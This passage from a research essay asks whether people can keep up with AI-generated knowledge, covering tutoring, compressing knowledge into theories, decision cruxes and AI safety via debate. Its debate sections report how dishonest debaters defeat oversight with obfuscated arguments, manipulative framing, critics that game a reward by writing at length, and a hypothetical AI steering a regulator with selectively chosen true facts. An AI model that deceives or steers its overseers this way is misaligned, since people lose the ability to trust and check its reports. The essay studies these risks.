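Northcutt and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop they call "recursive human self-improvement". A tutor makes people more capable, which helps them use the tutor better and learn still more. The GRE trial tests only the first step. Northcutt and colleagues gave the models simple prompts and little supporting software, so they expect AI tutors to improve further. Von Hippel suggests that developers could also keep testing small changes on students and adopting the ones that work.

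So far, there is little sign that more capable models teach much faster. Northcutt and colleagues detected no difference in learning among 12 AI tutors whose average cost ranged from 7 cents to $21 a session, even though experts clearly preferred some models' lesson plans to others'. The tutors averaged fewer than 200 sessions each, so the trial could have missed modest differences. Human tutoring doesn't seem to have improved much either. The 1982 review found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, and the 2020 review found 0.37. But both compared tutoring with the ordinary teaching of the time, which may have improved too.

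Even a tutor that kept improving would eventually be limited by the time people need to read and practise. In the earlier example, a reader took 95 hours to understand a 60-page paper, including seven attempts at each of 40 new techniques. Suppose a perfect explainer reduced this to one attempt per technique, with each attempt still taking 20 minutes. Practice would fall from 93 hours to 13, and the total from 95 to 15. The reader would learn about six times as fast, which would delay the decline by about five years with 1.5-fold output growth, 16 months with 4-fold growth and seven months with 25-fold growth. Readers who already knew most of the techniques would gain less, because they would have less to practise.

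The explainer could speed up learning further by making each attempt shorter. If practice took no time at all, which is impossible, only the two hours of reading would be left, and the reader would learn about 46 times as fast. If output grew 4-fold a year, that growth would cancel the speedup in only 2.8 years. Any further time savings would have to come from giving people less to read.

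## Can knowledge be compressed into less study time?

People can read less without understanding less if one simple theory replaces many separate results. In *Mathematical Problems* (1900), David Hilbert argued that mathematics need not grow too large for any one person to follow. He wrote that every real advance brings "sharper tools and simpler methods", which make earlier theories easier to understand and replace older, more complicated work. One of his examples was the calculus of variations, which is used to find the curve or surface that minimizes some quantity. Mathematicians used to confirm that they had found a minimum through extremely complicated calculations that weren't fully rigorous. Karl Weierstrass found a rigorous method that made much of this work unnecessary.

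Compressing knowledge into theories could do more than better tutoring to help people keep up with machine-produced knowledge. A tutor helps people learn each result faster, but total study time still grows with the number of results. A single theory can cover any number of results, so the study time per result could keep falling as output grows.

### From planetary tables to a law

In the late 16th century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of planets and stars. A table of the daily positions of the five planets visible to the naked eye would have over 180,000 entries per century. Johannes Kepler, who inherited Brahe's records, found that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse and sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Given these laws, six numbers describe a planet's orbit and its position on it, so about 36 numbers, including six for the Earth,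 can replace the table. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026), Kepler's methods also cut the error in Mars's predicted position from over 4 degrees to less than a sixtieth of a degree.

Isaac Newton then derived Kepler's laws from a single law of gravitation. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius r, the Sun's gravity produces an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. A planet that takes a time T to go around needs an acceleration of 4π²r/T² to stay on the circle. Setting the two equal gives

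$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\, r^3$$

The fraction is the same for every planet, so a student who knows Mars's distance from the Sun (1.52 times Earth's) can work out the length of its year (about 1.9 Earth years) without looking it up. The same law covers moons, comets, tides and falling apples.

This compression was slow. Kepler published the ellipse in 1609, and Newton published the law of gravitation 78 years later, in 1687. Compression has also been slow in mathematics. Avigad and Rebecca Morris studied proofs of a theorem about prime numbers that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet published in 1837. Mathematicians were still restating its proof 90 years later, in 1927.

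### How fast compression would have to work

Like tutoring, compression must keep reducing the average study hours per result almost as fast as output grows. If output grows 4-fold a year and the number of researchers grows 4 percent, the hours must fall by 74 percent every year.

History offers some support for Hilbert. By Price's figures, the scientific literature doubled every 10 to 15 years. If study time had grown in proportion, it would have doubled just as often, but Jones found that inventors started only about 0.6 years later each decade. Some of the difference must be due to compression, and the rest to specialisation, since each inventor learned a narrower part of the literature. This evidence comes from a period when the literature was growing by only 5 to 7 percent a year.

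A simple model shows what faster growth would require. Suppose that R results rest on I ideas, that each idea takes p hours to learn, and that each result takes e extra hours once the reader knows the idea behind it. The average time per result is then

$$c = \frac{I \times p}{R} + e$$

If one idea takes 100 hours to learn and each result takes 2 more, 40 results take 180 hours, or 4.5 hours each. With 400 results from the same idea, the average falls to 2.25 hours, but it can never fall below 2. Compression can keep up with rapid growth indefinitely only if the extra time per result is practically zero for most results, which means that people learn the theory without studying its consequences one by one.

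People treat planetary positions this way. Nobody studies where Mars will be on a particular night, but an astronomer can work it out and explain the answer. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad proposes, the astronomer arguably understands all 180,000 entries. The same reasoning fails when the consequences are hard to derive. Nearly all of mathematics follows from a short list of axioms, but a student who has learned them may still not understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hilbert's reply therefore works best for results that an expert could quickly reconstruct from a theory they already know.

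### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and others proposed a way to measure how far anything can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here U is a fixed programming language and |p| is the number of bits in program p. A one-line program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A short program can also print the first million digits of π, although they look random. But almost certainly no program much shorter than a record of a million coin tosses can print that record.

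Most strings of bits cannot be shortened much by any compression method, human or artificial. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million.

Findings worth having tend to be compressible to some degree, even though most possible strings are not. Nearly all of those strings are noise, whereas people look for findings that apply to new cases. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) cites early proofs in learning theory that a learner who can explain the data in fewer bits will do better on new data. When a body of results looks untidy, people usually can't show that it has no simpler theory, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity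 in general.

Knowledge can have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate it, and still be hard to learn. A short program could print every theorem that follows from the axioms of mathematics by trying all possible proofs in turn. The list of theorems is therefore extremely compressible, but the program would be useless as a textbook. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the program's running time, and human study time depends largely on the steps between a theory and its consequences.

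No computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such general method exists. Some short theorems must therefore have only enormously long proofs, which would take a long time to study. Nobody knows how many of these theorems people care about.

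Good lemmas (intermediate results that a proof can use repeatedly) can also save a lot of work. Aryal describes the philosopher George Boolos's example of a derivation that takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. The savings in real proofs are far smaller. In Mathlib, Aryal found that reusing repeated pieces could halve the length of only about 2 percent of proofs. But this measure counts only exact repetition, so it misses the general lemmas that mathematicians value most.

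### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this result, now called the four-colour theorem, in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove it in 1976. An educated person can follow the strategy of the proof in an afternoon.

Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Draw a dot for each region and a line between the dots of neighbouring regions, then add lines until they form only triangles. The added lines can't make the colouring easier. Give each dot the number 6 minus its number of neighbours. These numbers add up to 12, so some dots must have fewer than six neighbours. By moving the numbers between nearby dots according to fixed rules, mathematicians can show that the map must contain either a pattern from a certain list or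 a short loop of a kind they had already ruled out.

Each pattern on the list is "reducible", which means that it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. The simplest example is a region with three neighbours. If you remove it, you can colour the rest of the map with four colours, then put the region back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. The smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain one of the patterns on the list, so no such map exists.

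This argument takes up very little of the proof. Appel and Haken used 1,482 patterns, and a 1997 proof used 633. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) use more than 8,200 to prove a stronger theorem, which yields a faster way to colour maps. Their computer checks cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ local arrangements, sorted into groups, and take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. They wrote the argument and the code for people to read, but note that nobody needs to look at the patterns. All known correct proofs of the theorem rely on computers in this way.

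Fifty years of work have made the four color theorem more useful but haven't produced a proof that people can check by hand. Mathematicians understand why a finite check would settle the question, but not why every case in the check works out. Avigad quotes Thurston's view that the controversy over the 1976 proof came from a wish to understand it more than from doubt that it was correct. Many machine proofs may end up like this one. If understanding the outline is enough, people can keep up with far more of them, because the time needed to study an outline doesn't depend on the number of cases.

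### Do fields consolidate as they grow?

If Hilbert was right, new work in a growing field should regularly replace older work. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, and found that the most-cited papers become harder to displace as a field grows. The correlation between a field's ranking of its 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next is 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

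They also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, as one would expect when a simpler theory replaces an older one. The share of disruptive papers falls from 49 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13 percent in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, so authors keep their work close to those. And when new ideas arrive too quickly, readers' attention is split among them and none gets enough to spread through the field. Both effects would get worse if machines multiplied the number of papers, at least while people still did the reading.

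One of several other possible explanations for the pattern is that new fields explore many directions until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out, though they find that field size matters even after they account for the passage of time. A stable set of famous papers doesn't mean that a field has stopped advancing. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein, yet Chu and Evans concede that the field has hardly been stagnant.

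Citations are also a poor measure of compression, because scientists stop citing an idea once it is in every textbook. Physicists who use the law of gravitation seldom cite Newton. Some new ideas also spread quickly even in large fields. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds the study's hypothesis plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test, such as CRISPR gene editing and deep learning. Machine proofs are easy to check too, but a computer can confirm only that a new theory is correct, not that it is a better way to think. On balance, the study gives some reason to doubt that compression speeds up automatically when output does.

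### Can AI do the compressing?

AI systems might compress their own results, and they don't get overloaded as human readers do, but so far they tend to write long proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a machine proof of one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that was 4,357 lines of Lean, 16 times as long as the version in ordinary mathematical language.

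For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had established before each one, and compared the results with his proofs. Euclid's proofs average 314 words in a standard English translation, while GPT-6 Astra's averaged 375, Claude Opus 4.6's 568 and Claude Fable 5.1's 702. Definitions and axioms made up 40 to 48 percent of the models' citations but only 13 percent of Euclid's, because Euclid more often used powerful propositions that he had already proved. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer such propositions made almost no difference. The models' proofs lost some of the compression that Euclid had achieved, but the study didn't test how long readers spent on either version.

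Aryal found the same tendency in a sample of 96 Lean projects from OpenAI's mathematics library. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could become if the author proved each repeated piece once and reused it. The AI proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible saving, compared with 73 percent in Mathlib. Some of this gap comes from routine steps that Lean fills in automatically, but among proofs without such steps, the figures were still 55 percent for the AI and 86 percent for Mathlib. Mathlib's editors polish its proofs, but two human research projects also did better than the AI, at 82 percent.

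Models can learn to write shorter proofs. Gu and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite Lean proofs, rewarding it when the result was shorter and still correct. It cut proofs by an average of 87 percent on one set of problems and 57 percent on a harder set, and reduced one proof from 1,097 symbols to 76. The longest proofs remained hard to shorten. A short proof also isn't always clear, since a single command telling Lean to search for the answer doesn't explain why the result is true.

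Shortening proofs one at a time would still leave people with as many proofs to study. For people to keep up, AI systems would have to find theories that cover many results at once. Mathlib serves this purpose by stating lemmas in general form, but Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, reports that people still did almost all the work of adapting raw formal proofs for it. According to Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, machines now formalise results much faster than Mathlib's reviewers can process them, and many results remain isolated in separate collections. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* found that every file in one OpenAI release imported Mathlib but replaced its definitions of the central concepts, so readers had to check the new ones.

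AI could probably take over this work too. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length when readers can take a shared library for granted, and asks which library would best compress all known mathematics. A computer can calculate such lengths, so companies could train models to search for better libraries, though clarity would be harder to reward.

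Some people doubt that AI will learn to explain well. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that explaining a proof is probably much harder to automate than formalising it, because it requires a deep understanding of the proof's context and audience. Levent Doğan, whom Gamburd quotes, asks in reply why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. Gamburd doesn't assume that AI will remain unable to do so, and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before they accept a result. Doğan's question is hard to answer except by pointing to AI's present weaknesses, and the argument that people cannot keep up already assumes that AI can explain perfectly. That argument fails if AI can compress results fast enough, but a shorter text saves study time only if people can also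 learn from it quickly.

### Friction in exposition

Tao illustrates his warning about over-polished proofs with a page he kept from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which he had covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out. Tao distinguishes "artificial" friction, such as typing errors and poor organisation, from the "natural" friction that an author leaves at the difficult points. A good editor removes the artificial friction, but AI polishing can remove both kinds.

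This is one exceptional mathematician's recollection, and other readers may have given up on Bourgain. But it fits the experiment on word problems, in which people who had to correct their own mistakes improved most. A perfect explainer could remove the artificial friction and set the reader a problem wherever the natural friction used to be. This would shorten the text more than the study time.

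### Short statements and long prerequisites

A short statement can take a long time to learn. The law of gravitation fits on one line, but a student needs algebra to read it and calculus to derive an elliptical orbit from it. The forum post *the slogan strikes again* gives the example of a group, an abstract structure that the whole numbers share with many other mathematical objects. A mathematician who recognises a group can apply standard facts about groups instead of proving them again for each object, but only after learning the concept.

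Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many results the concept covers. In Avigad's example, a theorem about sums of two squares has a one-line proof for readers who know about numbers of the form a + bi. Suppose it takes five hours to learn about these numbers, and each theorem in the area then takes 10 minutes instead of 30. A reader has to study more than 15 theorems to save time. A number theorist will soon do so, but an engineer who needs only one theorem is better off with the clumsy algebra.

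New concepts also have to last long enough to repay the time spent learning them. Suppose an AI reorganises a field around better concepts, and a specialist who can study for 500 hours a year needs 300 hours to learn them. If the new framework lasts ten years, learning it takes an average of 30 hours a year. If the AI finds a better one every year, the specialist has only 200 hours a year left for new results. The AI could keep explaining its results in the older concepts, but the explanations would be longer. The framework that describes a field most briefly therefore does not always save people the most time.

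## Can people learn only what a decision hinges on?

Most people who use research have a decision to make and, like an engineer who needs a single theorem, gain little from a better theory of the whole field. A doctor choosing between two drugs can ignore nearly everything known about both and still choose well, provided the doctor learns the cruxes, the few facts that would change the decision.

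If an AI could pick out the cruxes, the study time people needed would depend on how many decisions they made rather than on how many results machines produced. Suppose a hospital committee makes 50 decisions a year, each with three cruxes that take two hours apiece to learn. The committee needs 300 hours of study a year, and that total stays the same if machine output quadruples, unless the new results bring more decisions or more cruxes per decision. The share of results that people understand would keep falling, but they might still understand enough to decide well.

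### What a fact is worth

In "Information Value Theory" (1966), the decision analyst Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of a fact before learning it. This value is the average outcome of deciding with the fact minus the average outcome of deciding without it.

Suppose option A is certain to be worth 100, while option B is worth 160 or 20 with equal chance. B is worth 90 on average, so the best choice without more information is A. Someone who could learn B's value first would take B when it was worth 160 and A otherwise, for an average of 130. The fact is therefore worth 30:

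$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(160) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100)}_{\text{knowing B's value}} - \underbrace{100}_{\text{not knowing it}} = 30$$

If B were worth either 90 or 20, A would be the better choice in both cases, so B's value would not be worth a minute's study. Nor would a theorem that changes no choice, however deep and surprising it is.

The calculation also limits how much study a crux deserves. If learning B's value took time worth 40, it would be better to choose A without learning it. This calculation suits people who care only about the average outcome. For people who mind risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility (how much a person values each outcome) from the most that the person should pay for the information. The two measures can give conflicting results.

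Facts can't always be valued one at a time. Suppose B is worth 160 if two test results agree and 20 if they disagree, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. Learning one result is worth nothing by itself, because the chance that the two agree is still even. Learning both is worth 30. An AI that left out every fact that couldn't change the choice on its own would leave out both results. A perfect explainer would present them together, but the person would still have two things to learn.

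An AI that already knew B's value could also recommend the better option, and the person could read that recommendation in a second. Learning the crux is worth the extra time only if the person wants to check the advice or might want something other than what the AI assumes.

### How much attention a crux deserves

The economist Christopher Sims added the cost of attention in "Implications of Rational Inattention" (2003), which he used to explain why people react slowly and imprecisely to economic news. People can process only a limited number of bits, so they choose which facts to follow and how closely. In a common version of the model, a person chooses what to learn so as to maximise

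$$E[u] - \lambda I$$

Here E[u] is the expected value of the outcome, I is the number of bits the person learns about the world, and λ is the value the person gives up to attend to one bit.

In the example, learning B's value for certain takes one bit, while a quick look that is right 90 percent of the time takes about 0.53 bits. Relying on the quick look yields an average of 123, so about half the attention gains 23 of the 30 points. Gaining the other 7 would take the remaining 0.47 bits, which isn't worthwhile if attention could gain more than about 15 points a bit elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a committee short of time may do better to understand ten cruxes roughly than to master one.

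People already explain things to one another selectively. Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence" (2019) and found that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that people cite only one or two causes out of many. A patient who asks why a doctor prescribed drug A rather than drug B may be satisfied to hear that B would damage their kidneys, although that doesn't explain how either drug works. Miller also found that people's biases affect which causes they select, so a short explanation that sounds natural may still leave out what the decision hinges on.

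### Material risk

British law has a rule for identifying what a medical decision hinges on. Under the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any "material" risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

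Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Women with diabetes are more likely to have large babies, and in 9 to 10 percent of their vaginal deliveries the baby's shoulders get stuck. Montgomery's obstetrician didn't tell her this. Complications followed, and her son was born with serious disabilities. The obstetrician testified that she didn't mention the risk because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. Her testimony is strong evidence that the choice between a vaginal delivery and a caesarean hinged on this risk.

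The lower courts had concentrated on the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was very small. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk's percentage alone does not determine whether it is material. Materiality also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives are. If the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth, it is an emergency for the mother too, whereas a planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby.

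The court answered the objection that doctors don't have time for such conversations by saying that the law has to make hurried doctors pause, and that other countries' health services had presumably adjusted to similar rules. It also said that a doctor doesn't meet the legal requirement by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature on a consent form, because the patient has to be able to understand what the doctor tells them.

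Patients often don't understand the treatment or trial they have agreed to. For "Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer" (2012), Jane Weeks and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,200 people receiving chemotherapy that could prolong their lives but was very unlikely to cure them. 69 percent of those with lung cancer and 81 percent of those with bowel cancer gave answers that didn't reflect how unlikely a cure was. Patients who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to be mistaken. In 2015 Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in clinical trials, and found that only about 55 percent could name even one risk.

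A perfect explainer would improve on these figures, since it would have unlimited patience and could ask patients to explain the decision back. Some people with advanced cancer may also prefer not to take in the truth, and the law allows patients to decline to hear about risks. But selecting the crux saves study time only if the person then learns it, and many patients missed the most important fact even in decisions that have few cruxes and that people care about intensely.

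### Following one path through an argument

A crux can rest on an argument too long for anyone to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for a person to judge such an argument without reading it all. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which made the most useful true statements. The proposal was mainly a method for training AI systems to be honest, but it also shows that a judge might have to study only a little of the argument.

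In their example, two AI debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each debater picks the point most likely to win. The debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and ends when neither debater can change the judge's mind.

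Counting prime numbers shows how much time this could save. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion), and Bob disputes her total. Alice has to give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the original. If the original total is wrong, at least one of the two new totals is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Similarly, 18 splits would narrow a 250,000-page argument to one page.

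*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical case. One AI writes a large change to a computer program, and another reviews it and claims that a certain function gives a wrong answer. The dispute narrows to one step, then to how some borrowed code behaves, and finally to which version of that code the company has installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the program.

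Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the disputed step and its two inputs. If the computation has m steps, the judge reads about

$$\log_2 m + 3 \text{ bits}$$

For a billion steps, the judge reads 33 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit, so if arguments quadrupled in length every year, the judge would read only two more bits each year. No method of debate can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits to decide any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input.

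These results are the best reply so far to the claim that longer machine arguments must take longer to study. But they assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who can evaluate any single step. In research mathematics, understanding one step may take weeks of preparation. The formula also covers only one debate, and more findings would mean more debates. When a debate ends, the judge has good reason to believe the conclusion but usually doesn't understand it well enough to explain it to anyone.

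### Flaws that nobody can locate

The judge who follows one path relies on Bob to find any flaw. Irving and colleagues state this as the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can defeat it by building an argument that both sides know contains a mistake but neither can find it.

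One example of the problem uses a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of primes. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that the large number has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. One of the claims must be false. But an honest debater who could tell which one was false would have made substantial progress toward finding the factors, which is extremely hard. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

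A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano built such arguments for every physics question they were studying and could not tell them from honest ones. The method is to keep adding plausible claims, each with about an even chance of being true, until enough of them are false to support the wrong answer. An honest expert may be unable to reply because they know the answer from long experience rather than from steps a layperson could follow.

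A 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial remedy. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob only has to say how probable each one is. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, Alice cannot show that Bob's doubts are mistaken, and Bob wins. Three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem and fixed it in a revised version released in July 2026.

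The protocol protects the judge by rejecting some true conclusions. Alice can win only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion would hardly change if the probabilities of its parts changed slightly. A long proof in which every step has to hold is very unstable. Mathematicians can check such proofs with Lean, but there is no similar check for a long chain of reasoning in economics or medicine. Experiments do not yet show how often this problem would arise in practice. Irving has said that later studies were too small or too limited to detect it.

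### How well people judge debates

Two trials compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and about half of them started with a false belief about their topic.

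| Trial | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both trials, people judged better after a debate but not after hearing one adviser. Debate was also quick, since each debater in the 2026 trial had three turns of at most 100 words, and a full debate takes about two and a half minutes to read.

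Still, 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing, which would have been right half the time because each question had two possible answers. The debate group also started well below half, so some of its gain may only be a return towards chance. Voting helped more than discussion, since people's accuracy stayed about the same when they talked the question over after the debate. People who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

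Debaters can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative presentation moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

There will never be enough people to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested that AI models could learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of them. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but gave most of the other models no significant benefit. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beats a single adviser only when the judging model is capable enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model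 in mathematics, and a weaker judge stayed accurate for much longer than it did in training without a critic. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early runs it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. AI judges could make machine results more reliable without taking up anyone's time, but then no person would learn the crux.

### Whoever picks the crux steers the choice

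Even if an explainer never says anything false, whoever selects which truths a person hears can still determine what that person chooses.

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011) gives the standard example. A judge convicts any defendant who is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty. Both the judge and the prosecutor know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. The judge convicts nobody if there is no investigation, and 30 percent of defendants if the investigation always finds the truth.

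The prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation. Suppose it always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so for a fraction q of the innocent. After a report that points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

This is at least one half as long as q is no more than 3/7. If the prosecutor chooses exactly 3/7, the results for 100 defendants are:

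| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100, although everybody knows that 70 are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, reasons perfectly and hears no lies.

Howard's method shows how little the investigation helps the judge. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and make 30 mistakes by freeing 30 guilty people. With it, the judge convicts those 30 but also convicts 30 innocent people, which is again 30 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the information has no value to the judge, even though it changed 60 verdicts. Being able to change a decision is therefore necessary for information to have value, but not sufficient.

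An AI trained to get drugs approved could do the same to a regulator. It might choose tests that a useless drug would often pass, report every result accurately, and present each pass as what the decision hinges on.

Real AI systems are persuasive even when they mainly supply information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a person. The AI, instructed to persuade by providing information, moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did and 5.6 points further than laypeople who had won a persuasion tournament. Persuasion can make a decision better or worse. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, 75 percent of people who started out wrong ended up right after a single adviser argued for the truth. Only 49 percent of people who started out right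 stayed right after the adviser argued for a falsehood.

### Rivals, questions and disclosure

One reply is to give the judge a second explainer with the opposite aim. In the prosecutor's case, a defence lawyer could pay for one more test that proves one of the 60 suspects guilty. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, just under half, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor would respond by proving one suspect innocent, which brings the guilty share of the rest back to exactly half. If they continue like this, they eventually expose the truth about every defendant. A prosecutor who expects such an opponent gains nothing by starting with the vague investigation.

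Rivalry therefore works well in theory, though it gives the judge more to read. It depends on the rivals really having opposite aims and different knowledge. Two copies of one model may miss the same things, and both may leave out an option that neither was trained to defend. Barnes and Christiano also found that a debater could mislead with claims that were all correct, because the opponent had to attack one of the claims. They changed the rules so that the opponent could dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.

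People could also insist on a right to ask further questions. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' trial could question the single adviser, but this didn't protect them from being misled. Checking other sources may not help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Asking questions is most useful to people who already suspect what an explainer has left out, and they need the least help.

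Disclosure rules keep the explainer from choosing which facts a decision hinges on. Under the Montgomery test, what a doctor must disclose depends on what the patient would find significant, not on what the doctor thinks best. The UK Supreme Court allowed doctors to withhold a risk if telling the patient would seriously harm their health, but warned them not to use this exception to prevent a choice they disagreed with. A similar rule for AI would require it to report any fact that would probably change the person's decision, including facts that count against its own recommendation. Courts could enforce the rule against doctors because another doctor could testify about what should have been disclosed. If only AI systems understood the research, the expert witness would have to be another AI.

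These safeguards are worth having unless the explainer is perfect and shares the person's aims, in which case it would have no motive to steer the person. The evidence is strongest for rival explainers, but the UK AI Security Institute still lists human trials of such methods among the problems it wants researchers to work on.

### Cruxes that nobody foresaw

Howard's method requires a list of the options and how each might turn out. A commenter on the forum post *value of information four examples*, who studied operations research, points out that in decisions such as choosing a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking one. The method also cannot estimate the value of a fact that would reveal a possibility missing from the list.

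An AI that knew every relevant result could tell people much of what they would otherwise miss, but it could not tell them about a crux that nobody had discovered. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the chemicals were neither poisonous nor flammable, and people then thought the decision hinged on those two properties. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the same chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. They were studying what happened to the chemicals in the upper atmosphere, not trying to choose a refrigerant. People who learned only the cruxes of present decisions would be poorly prepared to make discoveries like this. AI systems might make them instead and report the new crux, but people would then depend on the AI to notice that an old decision should be reconsidered.

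### Choices about goals

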